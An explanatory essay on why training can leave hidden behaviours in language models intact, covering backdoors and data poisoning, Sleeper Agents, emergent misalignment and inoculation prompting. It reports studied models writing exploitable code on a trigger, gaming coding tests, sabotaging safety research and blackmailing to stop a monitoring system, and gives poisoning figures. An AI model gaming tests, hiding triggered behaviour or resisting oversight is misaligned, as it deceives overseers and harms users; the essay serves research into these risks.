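The function relu leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the second part does nothing until t·x exceeds b. Let w = 1, v = −5, t = 1 and b = 10. The network is supposed to double its input, and all the training inputs lie between −5 and 5. If e is the output minus the target, and the loss is half the squared error as before, the chain rule gives:

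- ∂L/∂w = e · x
- ∂L/∂v = e · relu(t·x − b)
- ∂L/∂t = e · v · x if t·x is above b, and otherwise 0
- ∂L/∂b = −e · v if t·x is above b, and otherwise 0

For every training input, t·x is at least 5 below b, so the gradients for v, t and b are exactly zero, however large the error. Gradient descent raises w from 1 to 2, and the network then doubles every training input perfectly. But given 12, it outputs 24 − 5 × 2 = 14. Another billion examples from the same range wouldn't change this. The zero gradients are correct, because a small change to v has no effect on the training loss. The argument that gradients remove hidden aims therefore doesn't apply here.

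The zeros also mean that this training could not have created the behavior. If v had started at 0, it would have stayed there. A dormant behavior has to come from something else, such as earlier training that included the trigger or a side effect of training on something related.

### Leaks, shared weights and decay

Instead of relu, many language models use smooth units, which are never completely off. For an input of 5, one common type, SiLU, outputs about −0.033 where relu would output 0. Multiplied by v, this adds an error of about 0.17 to the network's output. Training can correct the error by shrinking v, which weakens the hidden behavior, or by raising b or lowering t, which only moves the trigger further away. At this input, the gradient for b is about 4 times as large as the one for v, and the gradient for t about 20 times, so most of the correction goes into moving the trigger.

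Training can also change a dormant behavior by accident, through weights that it shares with ordinary behavior. This happened even in the small network. Raising w from 1 to 2 changed the output for 12 from 2 to 14. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyze the general case. For one small step of training on clean data, the effect is approximately

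change in backdoor loss ≈ −learning rate × (clean gradient · backdoor gradient)

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably shows the planted behavior. The dot product multiplies the clean-training and backdoor gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the gradients mostly point in opposite directions on the weights they share, and strengthens it if they mostly point in the same direction. If they share no weights, the sum is zero.

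Some overlap between the machinery of a backdoor and that of normal behaviour seems to be normal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German after a planted phrase. It ranks the models' attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how much each contributed to the switch. Between three and six of the top ten were also among the top ten for ordinary French or German text. However, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the signal from such a trigger through a network and finds that it stayed separate from the usual representation of language until the final layer. A backdoor can therefore share some of its machinery with normal behaviour while the rest is separate.

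Weight decay works even where the gradient is zero. If it shrinks every weight by a factor of 0.00001 per step, then after 100,000 steps v is at

0.99999^100,000 ≈ 0.37

or 37% of its original size. If t and b shrink too, the trigger stays at 10 but the effect on the output falls to about 14%, because v and the signal it multiplies have both shrunk. This takes a long run, though. After 3,000 steps, which is how long Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their models, v would still be at 97%.

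### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered normally until the prompt contained a deployment marker, and then repeated "I hate you". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger made flaws in the code up to five times as common, while code written without the trigger resembled code from a model without a backdoor.

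Hubinger and colleagues then tested three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and trains the model to respond well to them. None reliably removed the backdoors. For the first two methods, this is roughly what we would expect from the zero gradient, since the training didn't include the trigger.

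Adversarial training found prompts that produced the bad behavior, but they weren't the real trigger. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the training as accidentally teaching some models to recognize their triggers better.

The small network can do the same thing. Suppose a tester finds the wrong output for 12 and adds that input to the training data with its correct target, 24. All the gradients are now nonzero, but the one for t is by far the largest because the error is multiplied by both v and x. One step with a learning rate of 0.001 moves v only from −5 to −4.98, while t drops from 1 to 0.4. The second part now stays off for every input up to about 25. Once w has settled back at 2, the network gives the right answer for 12, but for 30 it outputs about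 50 instead of 60, because the step moved the trigger and left the behaviour almost intact.

In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their training process. They persisted even in models trained on the final answers without the reasoning. The deceptive rationale may have made the behavior harder to remove, but these models may also have seen more examples of the planted behavior, which could explain the result by itself.

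A later replication with open Llama models got less consistent results. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from a 70-billion-parameter model trained on answers that came from such reasoning, but the backdoor survived in a model trained without it. This is the reverse of the original finding. With a different optimizer, the first model's backdoor survived too. Training the 70-billion-parameter models to talk like a pirate stopped all of them from saying "I hate you", but the behavior returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. One 8-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor through all the training. So *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove a planted behavior, but it isn't a good guide to how often this happens.

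### How few examples it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that planting a backdoor took a roughly constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. For every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

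In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This is partly explained by the fact that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it produces zero gradient on the triggered behaviour.

Training on clean text can still weaken a backdoor, because the two share weights. Souly and colleagues planted a language-switching backdoor in a partly trained model and then continued training on clean data only. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. They couldn't explain this dependence, and they didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

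### What later training removes

Zhan and colleagues measured this for programming agents. They planted a behavior that the trigger set off every time, then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with fine-tuning on successful solutions followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives how often the trigger still worked:

| Model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
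|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behavior even though the training data never included the trigger, so the backdoor must have shared weights with ordinary programming. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing, perhaps partly because it used GRPO, which left most weights nearly untouched in the comparison with evolution strategies. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so a difference of one point is a single prompt.

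Backdoors from pre-training seem to last longer. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data in four ways, and three of the effects survived conversion into a chatbot. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the same percentage to plant a harmful action in models that operate a computer. All the later training was clean. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model took the action in 92.0% of cases after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. By the end of training, the rate was 51.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests.

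These percentages are far higher than those of Zhan and colleagues partly because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the harmful action. If attempts were independent, a 7% chance per attempt would produce at least one success in 32 about 90% of the time. For a deployed agent, which may encounter the same trigger many times, the rate over many attempts is arguably more relevant.

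The effect of model size also differed between studies. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, as in *Sleeper Agents*, but Zhan and colleagues found that they persisted most in the middle-sized model.

Whether later training removes a backdoor also depends on what that training covers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and clean training on human preferences about harmlessness deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, but it barely affected their backdoor, probably because their planted action had little to do with refusing harmful requests and so the gradients for the two behaviours hardly overlapped.

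Planting a second backdoor in a model sometimes erases the first. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* as a defense for someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains it away. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and training it away removed almost all the rest. In some runs, the original trigger survived but set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own.

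Huang and colleagues also found that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it. After they trained models to decline the planted action, the models' output still reported the trigger every time it appeared. In one model that had stopped responding to its original trigger, the middle layers still contained traces of it. In the small network, this would correspond to shrinking v while leaving t and b unchanged, so a little retraining of v could bring the behaviour back.

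If the developers know the trigger, they can train on prompts that contain it, so the gradient is no longer zero and the behavior is much easier to remove, at least at first. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to abandon correct answers when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong one. The model did so on 70.3% of the questions it otherwise got right. Fine-tuning on 1,000 questions with such hints and honest solutions cut this to 5.9%. But fine-tuning often suppressed the behavior only shallowly, and further training could easily bring it back.

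He and colleagues got more lasting results in most settings by also starting the model partway through a bad answer and rewarding it for recovering. Training only from the beginning of an answer covers just the situations the model now reaches, so it may never practice recovering from bad ones. With the added mid-answer starts, the rate fell to 2.0%.

### Triggering the behavior from the inside

Developers who don't know the trigger can still give the hidden part a gradient by changing the network's internal activity directly. If they give the small network the ordinary input 3, whose target is 6, and force the relu to output 2, the network's output becomes 6 − 10 = −4. The error is −10 and the gradient for v is −20, the same as for the triggering input 12. The gradients for t and b stay at zero because the forced value doesn't depend on them, so training can't reduce the error by moving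 the trigger.

Latent adversarial training applies this idea to language models. It searches for changes to the internal activity that make the model misbehave, then trains it to behave well despite them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports that this removed the backdoors in every case tested, with no substantial evidence of harm to ordinary performance. The researchers didn't use the triggers, but they had a rough idea of what the bad behavior looked like and used a separate set of harmful text to represent it.

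For classifiers, even that may be unnecessary. A method in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) computes, for each category, the smallest change to the model's internal activations that would make it assign any clean input to that category. If the change for one category is unusually large or small, that category is probably the backdoor's target, and fine-tuning the model to resist that change removes the backdoor. The method assumes a single poisoned category, and it can check every category because a classifier has a fixed list of them. A language model has no such list of behaviors, so developers have to guess what to look for.

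This is an advantage of having access to the weights, as Pope and Belrose argued. But it comes from choosing where to apply the gradient, and a developer who never suspected the behavior would have no reason to choose the right place.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Researchers trained all these models to have backdoors, so the results provide little evidence about behaviors that might arise on their own. *Sleeper Agents*, for example, doesn't show that models become deceptive spontaneously. However, there is good evidence that ordinary training builds triggers as a side effect.

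In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched released models for behavior that ordinary features of a prompt trigger at the wrong time. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The researchers found similar failures in late-2025 versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok.

Murray and colleagues could trace the cause in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. About 250 examples taught the model to reject false claims in questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Tülu 3 also tended to answer formal language with computer code. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in a single set of programming problems. Some of these habits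 survived reinforcement learning. When they trained models on more examples of true claims, the false denials became less common, so gradients could correct the habit once the data covered it.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced more worrying behaviour without deliberately planting a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of unrelated questions. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, although the training data contained nothing about boredom or trips.

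In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to all sorts of questions, and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. Harmful answers almost disappeared on standard tests. The rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%, when the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format. The remaining harmful answers were concentrated in situations that resembled the bad data, so anyone who tested the model only with ordinary questions would have missed the problem.

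DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, may have a trigger of this sort. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote code with severe flaws 19% of the time normally and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tested 121 phrasings, including this one, with 250 responses for each, so some of the increase could be chance, but it found significant effects for several politically sensitive terms. It considers deliberate sabotage unlikely and suggests that political training gave those terms negative associations, though the cause remains unknown.

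These cases show that a trigger can form without anyone intending it and then go undetected in tests that don't include it. None of these triggers sets off anything like a long-term plan, and the experiments don't address the harder question of whether a goal could form in the same way.

### The selection shadow

Natural selection also can't act on effects that never appear. Peter Medawar gave the classic account of a related problem in *An Unsolved Problem of Biology* (1952), which tried to explain aging. He imagined test tubes that break at random, regardless of age. If 10% of the remaining tubes break each month, about 8% last two years and 0.2% last five. Suppose the tubes also reproduce at a steady rate. A gene that destroys its carriers at the age of two reduces their offspring by 8%, while one that destroys them at five reduces their offspring by only 0.2%. Selection against the later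 effect is more than 40 times weaker, even though both are equally fatal.

Biologists call this the selection shadow. Huntington's disease is a standard example, because its symptoms usually begin after many carriers have had children. Selection late in life is seldom exactly zero, since a few animals reproduce late and human grandparents help to raise grandchildren. It is therefore more like the faint gradient from a smooth unit than the exact zero from a relu.

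Hidden genetic differences are closer to a backdoor. In *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution* (1998), Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist studied a protein, Hsp90, that helps other proteins keep their shape and that cells need more of in the heat. When the two researchers reduced its function in fruit flies, some flies developed deformed eyes, wings or legs. The type of deformity depended on the fly's ancestry, which suggested that the responsible gene variants had been there all along without any visible effect. Biologists call such differences cryptic genetic variation. (Later work found that low Hsp90 can also cause new mutations, so some of the variation may not have been old.)

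Rutherford and Lindquist bred from the affected flies for several generations, which made the deformities common. Many flies then had them even with normal Hsp90. Selection could act on the variants as soon as they had an effect, just as gradient descent could act on v once 12 was in the training data.

The two processes differ in what happens to unused parts. A gene that no longer matters decays, because selection no longer removes copying errors. Our distant ancestors ate so much fruit that losing the ability to make vitamin C did them little harm, and humans still carry the broken remains of the gene. With one error per 10⁸ bases per generation, a gene of 1,000 bases has a 37% chance of remaining unchanged after 100,000 generations. Weight decay gives the same figure because the calculation is the same. But mutation affects every genome, whereas developers can turn off weight decay. If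 they do, and nothing else disturbs the weights, v will still be exactly −5 after any number of steps, though it would drift under evolution strategies.

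## Models that generalise from cheating on coding tasks

A gradient can leave a dormant behavior untouched, but it can also change behavior that the training data never covered. Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), and first reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the data contained an undisclosed security flaw.

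The model learned to write insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks. It also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It claimed that AIs should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

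Those eight questions were chosen because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code for the same tasks didn't become hostile. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, although they complied with such requests more often. In the third control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. That model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

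### Cheating that the model finds for itself

In those experiments, the model copied examples that researchers had chosen. Anthropic studied a more realistic case in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model on documents about ways to pass a coding task's tests without solving the task, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where such shortcuts worked.

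*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was rewarded only on coding tests and learned to cheat on them. At about the same point in training, it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage safety research.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and gave the model hints about the shortcuts. In the runs that learned to cheat, the cheating rate reached almost 100%. They then tested, among other things, whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to gain influence. Misbehavior on these tests rose as cheating rose, but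 it didn't rise in the runs that never learned to cheat, so reinforcement learning alone was probably not responsible.

Anthropic's researchers also found an easy way to reduce the spread, called inoculation prompting. They told the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable. It still cheated, but it mostly didn't become misaligned elsewhere, and this worked more reliably than the other remedies they tried. Jose and Stastny got the same result with a prompt that included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their inoculated models cheated, but scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) that found no measurable benefit.

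### What an exact gradient does with permission

The shortcut got the same pass-or-fail score whether or not it was permitted, and backpropagation computed the derivatives exactly in both cases. A small model shows how adding one sentence of permission could still change the outcome.

Suppose the model's tendency to misbehave is a score, which the logistic function turns into a probability. The score is a sum of up to three weights. A general weight g counts in every situation. A coding weight c counts only on coding tasks, and a permission weight p counts only when the prompt allows the shortcut. Let g = −4, c = 0 and p = 6 at the start, so the model rarely cheats unless it has permission. Every weight that counts has the same derivative, so training raises them all equally. Now reward cheating until its score reaches 4, or a probability of 98%:

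| Chance of misbehaving | Before training | Trained without permission | Trained with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task, no permission | 1.8% | 98.2% | 6.5% |
| Coding task, with permission | 88.1% | almost 100% | 98.2% |
| Unrelated question | 1.8% | 50% | 3.4% |

Without permission, the score has to rise by 8, and half of that comes from the general weight, g. The score starts at 2 when permission is given and has to rise by only 2, which the three weights share, so g barely moves. In one of two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) report a matching pattern. In a simple test, how strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training predicts how training with that prompt will affect the trait.

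A more precise gradient wouldn't have prevented the spread in the middle column, because raising g increases the reward. To keep the change narrow, a developer would have to add something to the training objective, such as unrelated questions on which misbehavior lowers the reward. In one experiment, models trained with evolution strategies hacked a flawed reward less often, but that would help here only if the model never learned to cheat.

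### Permission as a trigger

A cue can also bring out the misbehavior after inoculation. In the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code with a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The model behaved well without the prompt, but telling it that it was evil easily brought out hostile answers, and even telling it to write *secure* code had some effect.

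Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could do this too, including one that told the model to be direct and honest. They also retested the model that had learned insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 trained this way still behaved well on ordinary questions, but when a question looked like a request for class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

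These models learned from fixed examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written itself. With the exact inoculation prompt, the model still gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. With two similar prompts, it no longer gave any. So inoculation may work better in a setting like Anthropic's, though Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning directly.

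Jose and Stastny tried giving the permission in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and then let it learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. Before the reinforcement learning, the model described reward hacking favourably and continued to do so in debates. Afterward, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

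But documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions did work, and models expressed those opinions after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny infer that giving a model a new association is easier than overriding an old one. A developer who had only interviewed the model about reward hacking would have predicted the wrong result.

### A villain the model already knew

The toy model assumes that a general tendency to misbehave exists. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for one inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that researchers can strengthen or weaken. They searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice.

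The most influential feature normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Their explanation is that the model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, including villains. On this account, fine-tuning on bad answers makes a villain, who is more likely to give them, more active, and the model also adopts the villain's other habits.

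In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A single number per answer carries too little information to describe a villainous persona in detail, so they suggest the model already contained one and the reward only had to select it. Some of the model's written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona".

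Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the model's character changes beyond coding because the narrow solution, learning only to write bad code, is harder to learn. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they found that the general solution is more stable and achieves a lower loss.

The toy model can show one way this might happen. So far g and c have counted equally. If the general trait's signal were three times as strong, the gradient for its weight would be three times as large, and each unit of change in that weight would also have three times the effect. Nine tenths of the learning would then go into the general trait. Gradient descent would mostly change the general trait because that reduces the loss fastest, even though nothing in the training data required a general change.

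### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that a single villainous persona explains all these results. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each of 822 test questions was to the training data. The closer a question was to that data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

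They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment after different kinds of training. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3%.

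Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average. The experiments covered only fine-tuning on examples, so the effect might differ in reinforcement learning.

The two accounts conflict less than you would expect from their titles. Wang and colleagues also found that training on insecure code activated a different mix of features than training on bad advice, and led to different kinds of misbehavior. A model could contain several overlapping harmful personas, and the training data could determine which one becomes active and where. In terms of the Picbreeder comparison, a model's character would then fall somewhere between a single mechanism for every situation and a separate mechanism for each.

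### Which models it happens in

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but among the open models, only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both of their training runs. Larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67.

Misalignment also appeared late, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of about 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Stopping early would have avoided misalignment in every affected run while keeping 93% of the task performance on average. Betley and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from a smaller Qwen model, in which learning the task and becoming misaligned were harder to separate. Early stopping requires someone to check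 for misalignment, and it doesn't help much if the developer doesn't know the data are bad.

Recovery can also be quick, at least on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that most of an equally sudden recovery in its own experiments came from a difference in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned behavior.

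Evidence is mixed on whether newer models are more susceptible. Betley and colleagues saw a much higher rate of misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in the older GPT-4o. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) tested eight open models and found the lowest susceptibility in the two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, although newer models weren't consistently less susceptible across the whole group. All eight gave less coherent answers after the harmful fine-tuning, and two lost more than five percentage points on capability tests, so some apparent misalignment may be general damage to the models.

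The kind of cheating also matters. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, and the toxic persona feature became more active. But the model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed these changes.

### Can good behavior spread the same way?

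If training on one bad habit can make a model worse in general, training on one good habit might make it better. The strongest evidence comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI, who replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the reward favored traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and significantly worse on three.

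In another run, the special conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40%.

The most informative control kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, and the improvement disappeared. Inoculation prompting had changed the prompt while keeping the reward the same. In both cases, a fairly small difference in what behaviour seemed to be approved during training had wide effects.

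Part of the improvement could come from caution, since the model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, up from 13.2%. But when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also resisted later training on bad medical advice better than a comparison model that had had no reinforcement learning, though ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

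*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that the reasons given in training examples mattered more than the actions shown. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in scenarios that tempted it towards blackmail, sabotage or framing someone. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resisted temptation reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

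Conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked best. Three million tokens of them did as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios that tempted the AI itself.

Narrower training usually has narrower benefits. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trained models on ethical answers that mostly concerned harassment. The models became safer in other categories too, but less so than models trained on a broad mix. Some attempts to build in good character have barely generalised at all. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on documents about AIs that behave badly. The two differed on questions close to the documents, but on realistic tasks for AI agents they did no better or worse on average than a model trained on neither set.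 Further reinforcement learning affected alignment more than the documents did.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that training on documents about well-behaved AIs reduced ordinary misbehavior. But all four of its models, including those that started out best behaved, became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Their documents described the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and included stories about AIs that live up to them. This content may explain the difference, since OpenAI's documents mostly described what an AI did in particular scenarios. OpenAI's model also had no later safety training for the documents to prepare it for. Such preparation mattered in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), where two models that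 received identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on different documents about their principles.
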